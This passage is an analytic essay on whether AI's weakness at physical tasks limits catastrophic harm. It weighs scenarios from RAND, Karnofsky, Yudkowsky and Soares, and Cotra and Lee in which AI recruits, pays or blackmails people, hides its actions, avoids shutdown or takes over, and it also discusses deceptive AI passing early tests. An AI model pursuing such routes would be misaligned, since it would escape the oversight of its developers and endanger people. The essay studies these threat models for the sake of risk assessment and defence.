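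The same panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. But the panel's definition covers only non-physical work, so such a system could exist while robots still struggled with physical tasks such as laundry.

Prominent forecasts about physical machines have more often been too optimistic. In 2015, the head of Google's driverless car project said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence. A year later, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. This history supports the slower forecasts for robots that must handle unfamiliar objects safely. It is a weaker guide to jobs that language models could do with existing robots, because progress on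 those jobs depends partly on the same training methods that made the mathematics forecasts so wrong.

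## How digital strength and physical weakness bear on the chance of serious harm

If robots stay clumsy for another decade or more, as many roboticists expect, AI might seem unable to do the worst kinds of damage. Killing large numbers of people, or destroying what they depend on, requires physical action, which AI does poorly. People must therefore carry out any such plan, and they can refuse, make mistakes, get caught or warn others. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding an organisation to study the safety of AI-controlled machines, state the premise that digital intelligence acts on the physical world "only through human hands".

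The evidence so far fits this argument fairly well. Reports of the digital attacks of 2025 and 2026 mention large losses but no deaths, and an attacker who used AI failed to reach the controls of a Mexican water utility. Few novices finished the core tasks in the laboratory trial, whether or not they had AI. The argument is stronger for larger harms, because people have many chances to stop a plan with many physical steps.

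The argument that physical weakness limits the serious harm AI can do wrongly treats physical action as one skill. Household chores mostly test whether a robot can handle things without breaking them. Causing damage takes less care, and software already controls much dangerous machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* points out that people drive cars, run factories and perform surgery remotely, so an AI with human-level cognitive abilities could do the same if it had suitable machines to control. The argument also leaves out theft, espionage and blackmail, which can be very serious without any physical step.

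### A plan with five digital steps and one physical step

Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, all of which must succeed. An AI completes each of the five digital steps 90% of the time, but the robot it controls completes the physical step only 5% of the time. If a person does the last step instead, that step succeeds 60% of the time:

With the robot: 0.9⁵ × 0.05 ≈ 3%

With the person: 0.9⁵ × 0.60 ≈ 35%

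Adding the person makes the plan twelve times as likely to work. The AI also helps the person, because if the same person had no AI and managed each digital step only half the time, the whole plan would succeed about 2% of the time. In this example, the AI and the person pose a serious threat only when they work together.

The gap also affects how much an improvement in digital skills matters. If the AI's success rate on each digital step rises from 90% to 99%, the chance that the whole plan succeeds rises from 3% to about 5% with the robot, and from 35% to 57% with the person.

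These figures are for a single attempt. Retries raise the chance of success and detection lowers it. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the chance that a failed attempt leads someone to stop the attacker for good, then the chance of eventual success with unlimited attempts is

P = p / (p + d(1 − p))

| Who does the physical step | One attempt | Unlimited attempts, d = 20% | Unlimited attempts, d = 50% |
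|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 3% | 13% | 6% |
| Person | 35% | 73% | 52% |

Good detection therefore helps a lot against an attacker who usually fails, but less against one who often succeeds on the first attempt. This is a reason to be cautious about tests such as AISI's Zero Energy, where no human defender was watching.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the 35% means that about a third of plans always work, while the rest contain an error that the AI can't detect. Ten attempts at one plan would then still have only a 35% chance of success, compared with about 99% if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures. Correlation can also help an attacker, because a single flaw in widely used software may open thousands of systems to attack at once.

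### Networked infrastructure

Software already runs the machinery in water systems and power plants, so an intruder who reaches the controls doesn't need a robot to cause physical damage. A model completed an attack of this kind in AISI's small Cooling Tower simulation. In real attacks, intruders have destroyed refrigeration equipment and briefly stopped a water plant, but nobody has established that AI supplied the decisive skill in either case.

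The remaining barriers include manual controls, separate safety equipment, spare capacity and the need to understand the particular plant. Better hacking does not remove any of these, although a model that was also good at engineering would make the plant easier to understand.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually as earlier technologies did, want most protection placed at points like these. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that hardening critical infrastructure protects against both criminals who use AI and an AI that acts against its developers' intentions. For example, a pump that can't exceed a safe pressure is protected against both.

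### People who are paid, persuaded or already willing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, regard an AI's lack of hands as a minor obstacle. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI could get people to help by paying, tricking, blackmailing or simply asking them. They compare this with crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison.

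Their evidence consists of anecdotes. Language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back. These cases show that AI output can get people to act, even when nobody intends it to. But going to a parade is easy, legal and fun, so they are weak evidence that people would commit a serious crime. The crime bosses also had loyal associates and a reputation for punishing traitors before they went to prison.

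Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that participants in published tests of AI persuasion had little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. Some tests only asked whether people believed a claim, and one of the tests with higher stakes asked them to give up a £20 bonus to charity. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to their essay, argues that there is no reason for the limit of persuasion to be at the human level, because exceptionally charismatic people keep exceeding what their neighbours would have thought possible and natural selection did not maximise human persuasiveness.

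This disagreement matters less than it seems to, because ordinary persuasion, tried on enough people, could be sufficient. Someone who takes a well-paid job may not be acting against their own interests, and someone who has fallen for a lie does not know they are acting against theirs. Some people need no persuading because they have their own purposes, as did the state-backed spies who used Claude in 2025 and the military staff who approved targets in Iran.

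For people willing to cause serious harm, the remaining barrier is competence. Novices in the laboratory trial lacked practical skill, among other things. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute that the need for such skill is a dependable safeguard, partly because at least one past attacker mastered difficult practical work. A single success doesn't show how many people tried and failed, but it does show that the barrier can be overcome, so a safety assessment shouldn't rest on it alone.

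Recruiting people also risks exposure. If each helper has a 5% chance of alerting the authorities, a plan with one helper stays secret 95% of the time, a plan with 20 helpers 36% of the time, and a plan with 100 helpers less than 1% of the time. The true rate would vary widely, and people who don't know what their work is for have less to report. Even so, harm requiring two or three people seems much more plausible than harm requiring hundreds.

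### Physical work done to order

An AI can also get physical work done by ordering it online from a company. Couriers, workshops and contract laboratories have skilled staff, so the physical step does not have to depend on a clumsy robot or an untrained accomplice. The company may not know that an order is part of something harmful.

There is less evidence about this route than about the others. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory, but they present this as a possibility and do not describe a case. A harmful order may look like any other, so the lack of known cases is not evidence that the route is closed.

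The main barrier is screening, meaning checks on who is ordering and what they want. Narayanan and Kapoor think screening is the best place to address biological risks from AI, and they expect AI to improve it. In the six-step example, a professional who completed the last step 95% of the time would raise the plan's chance of success to 56%. Screening that caught nine in ten harmful orders would bring it back down to about 6%, almost as low as with the robot. But someone rejected by one company may try another, so screening's effectiveness depends heavily on whether companies share warnings and whether the least careful ones screen at all.

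### Vehicles and robots

The gap between AI's digital and physical abilities looks smaller where software already controls the machines. Driverless taxis drive across cities without help, and GPT-6 Astra completed most of the harmful tabletop tasks it attempted with real robot arms. Isola thinks language models could soon operate many kinds of connected robots, and notes that these connections could also be vulnerable to hacking.

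Yudkowsky and Soares think hacking might not be necessary, because companies may choose to put their AI systems in charge of robot fleets. They also believe today's robots lack good software more than good hardware. If they are right, a better model could very quickly make existing robots much more dangerous, though not at delicate work if Brooks is right that they lack a sense of touch.

For now, the limits of available machines are a substantial barrier to AI causing physical harm. Most robots are fixed in place, slow or unable to work for long, and people nearby can often switch them off or walk away. Vehicles have fewer of these limits. The greatest concern is therefore machines that are already fast, mobile or armed, because an AI would need permission or stolen access to use them rather than dexterity.

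### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The physical gap matters least when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, because the person can do the physical work and supplies the intent. The risk then depends on how much AI adds to that person's abilities. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen considers this the most important danger. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues that the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligent AI will confer and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI ever escapes control. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk.

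Safeguards inside the model offer limited protection against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model helping to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, because that information is in the criminal's own software. They therefore favour email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

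Poor physical skill makes each hour of a robot's work more dangerous, but it also leads companies to keep robots away from people. Accidental injuries could therefore rise as robots improve and companies use them more. If robots caused a tenth as many injuries per hour but worked a hundred times as many hours, the expected number of injuries would rise tenfold. Some of those injuries would replace ones that people would have caused doing the same work.

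Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulators to limit accidents. They note that the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of other driverless car companies, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. California's November 2026 ban on Waymo's freeway driving partly supports their view, since the regulator acted even against the company they present as the safest. But it acted only after cars had repeatedly entered closed lanes. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that transport is a favourable case for their argument. Crashes can be traced to a faulty product fairly easily, whereas researchers still dispute what harm social media's recommendation software has done.

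The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, not the most careful, will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly at institutions that hadn't adopted it. Such use can cause physical harm without a robot, because a person acts on the AI's output. Similar overreliance may have contributed to the Minab strike. The strike doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, but they thereby leave out the field in which AI is already closest to lethal force.

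Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. AI's weakness at physical tasks matters most here, because no person has to want this outcome. Without a willing human helper, the AI would have to find people or machines to do physical work for it, keep them working, and prevent people from cutting off its power.

### RAND's four requirements for extinction

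A team at RAND, a US research organisation, examined the most extreme outcome, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The three team members started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction and set aside whether it would try.

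The team considered whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The team still judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat if the AI could also reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but industrial production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could.

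None of these scenarios could happen by accident, and the team concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, because the last survivors would outlive the society that maintained the AI

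Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any one of the four were missing. But he also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The second and fourth requirements explain why physical weakness offers real protection against extinction, but it offers much less against smaller catastrophes. The RAND team excluded disasters that would kill a large share of humanity but leave survivors, and an AI or a person could cause one of those without planning for what came afterwards. The third requirement also gives some support to those who worry more, because it assumes that an AI might get people to do its physical work.

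### Whether digital power is enough

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates of both, he calculates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, before the copies earned money to rent more computers.

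Karnofsky asks readers to imagine hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks that would be alarming, so a large population of AI systems without bodies should be too. The AI systems could make money, recruit human allies and operate machines remotely. They would also need somewhere safe from shutdown, which human allies might rent for them. He thinks companies will probably have connected AI to large numbers of robots and weapons by then, for ordinary commercial or military reasons.

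The scenario assumes that the AI systems share a goal hostile to humanity and cooperate to pursue it. Karnofsky sets aside why they would, and he calls his account of how they might avoid shutdown speculative. A hundred million copies could make every digital step in a plan nearly certain to succeed and try thousands of plans at once, but the extra copies would not add any physical capacity. The argument therefore depends heavily on recruiting people or on machines that people have already put under AI control, and the evidence that AI could recruit people for something terrible is weak.

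Yudkowsky and Soares would call this a failure of imagination, because an AI has many possible routes and needs only one to work. That is a good reply to the claim that no route exists, but it is less persuasive as evidence that one would work often enough, since ten unlikely routes may all fail for the same reason, such as early detection.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the important quantity is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They accept that AI's capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they want to stop capability from turning into power. An AI that is very good at hacking but cannot load a dishwasher has high capability but limited power. Their tools include regular audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the principle of "least privilege", under which each system gets only the access it needs.

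Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI does enormous harm by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They expect organisations to test an AI on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before it controlled anything important. Some AI systems have already behaved deceptively, so one might pass the early tests and misbehave later, but they consider this an engineering problem that AI can help to solve. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor on the downsides of exceptional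 government measures.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near the human level. But it expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, and it says that relying on ordinary controls after that would be like relying on a good password to keep out a national intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies don't rely on computer security alone, because they also need to know that their staff are loyal. The group also rejects treating speculative risks as a separate category. In early March 2020, the claim that the new coronavirus would cause a global disaster still rested on unproven assumptions, yet preparing for it would have been wise.

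The AI Futures Project has the better argument on that last point, because being unsure whether a risk is zero is not a reason to treat it as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about where to intervene, since limits on access guard against several kinds of harm and can be adopted without settling how intelligent AI will become. But those limits protect people only as long as companies and armed forces accept the drawbacks, while today's gap between digital and physical ability protects people without anyone having to act.

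### How long AI will depend on people

AI also needs people to generate its electricity, make its chips and repair its machines. An AI that planned ahead would have a strong reason not to kill those people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee and Ajeya Cotra of METR debate when this dependence might end. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. It would have to run the mines, chip factories, power plants and robots by itself.

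Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their "brains", in which case rapid progress in AI could make existing bodies useful. Lee stresses durability and the cost of repairs. Six years before the debate, he reported on a simple delivery robot that drove along pavements at four miles an hour and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company behind it has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere.

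Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Cotra also sees some chance that superintelligent AI would bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny, self-replicating machines based partly on biology.

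Lee and Cotra both expect a less demanding milestone before full self-sufficiency, in which AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more sooner, though he hopes people would refuse. He estimates it would take tens of millions of workers, because someone has to be at each mine and telephone pole for the 1% of the job that a robot can't do. Cotra thinks thousands of workers might be enough if millions of robots did the rest.

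An AI's dependence on people for physical work is a limited safeguard. It gives the AI a reason to keep people alive but not necessarily to leave them free, just as a dictatorship depends on its population and can still coerce it. It also doesn't protect against an AI that doesn't plan far ahead, or against a person who uses AI to do harm.

AI's dependence on human workers might end quickly once robots could build more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical automation to start later than cognitive automation and proceed more slowly, because a new AI system can run as millions of copies at once, while manufacturing millions of a new robot takes years. In the first stage, AI would direct human workers, which would not require better robots. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They round down from twelvefold,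 which they get by multiplying a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving to manual jobs.

Fully automated factories would come next. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but with abundant AI labour Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect self-replicating robots to double in number in about a year. As production became cheaper, the growth rate might double after every one to five doublings of the stock. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the stock, starting from a doubling time of one year, a million robots would become 512 million in just over five years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy would initially double its output roughly every year.

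These calculations describe what could happen after robots can do essentially all physical work, so they are not evidence about when that will be. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough note, and its first stage looks optimistic because it assumes that AI advice can make average workers perform like the best ones. The 2025 laboratory trial gave little sign of that. The calculations show that even after a long period of slow progress in robotics, what follows could still be fast.

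### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The coding skill that makes AI dangerous also helps people protect their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favour, because they can find and fix flaws in their own code before anyone exploits them. Google, for example, added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. If developers trained models to refuse all such work, defenders would lose this help, while determined attackers could train their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want researchers to measure the balance between attack and defence in each field, not just AI's ability to attack.

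Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on the slowest step on each side. Suppose that after a flaw becomes public, an attacker needs ten days to write an exploit and a company needs seven days to install the fix, so the company is safe with three days to spare. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day and the company still takes seven, its systems are exposed for six days, even if AI wrote the fix in minutes. Developers avoid this race when they find and fix flaws before releasing the software. So AI could eventually make new software much safer while making the next few years more dangerous for anyone who runs old software.

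Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, called the Zero Energy result a significant step up and said that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", Help Net Security reports. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The centre advises them to install security fixes within hours rather than days, remove systems from the internet where possible, watch continuously for intruders and rehearse their recovery. Until they can replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, update or monitor, it advises them to assume that intruders may already be inside.

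Most of this advice would work equally well against a skilled human attacker, as Haigh intended. It is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that familiar defences remain the right ones, but it gives organisations far less time to apply them. Developers can extend that time by giving defenders early access to new models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but only until open-weight models catch up.

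AI's physical weakness can slow defenders too. An AI can find a flaw in a pump controller's software and write a fix in an afternoon, but a technician may still have to visit the site, shut down the pump and install the fix.
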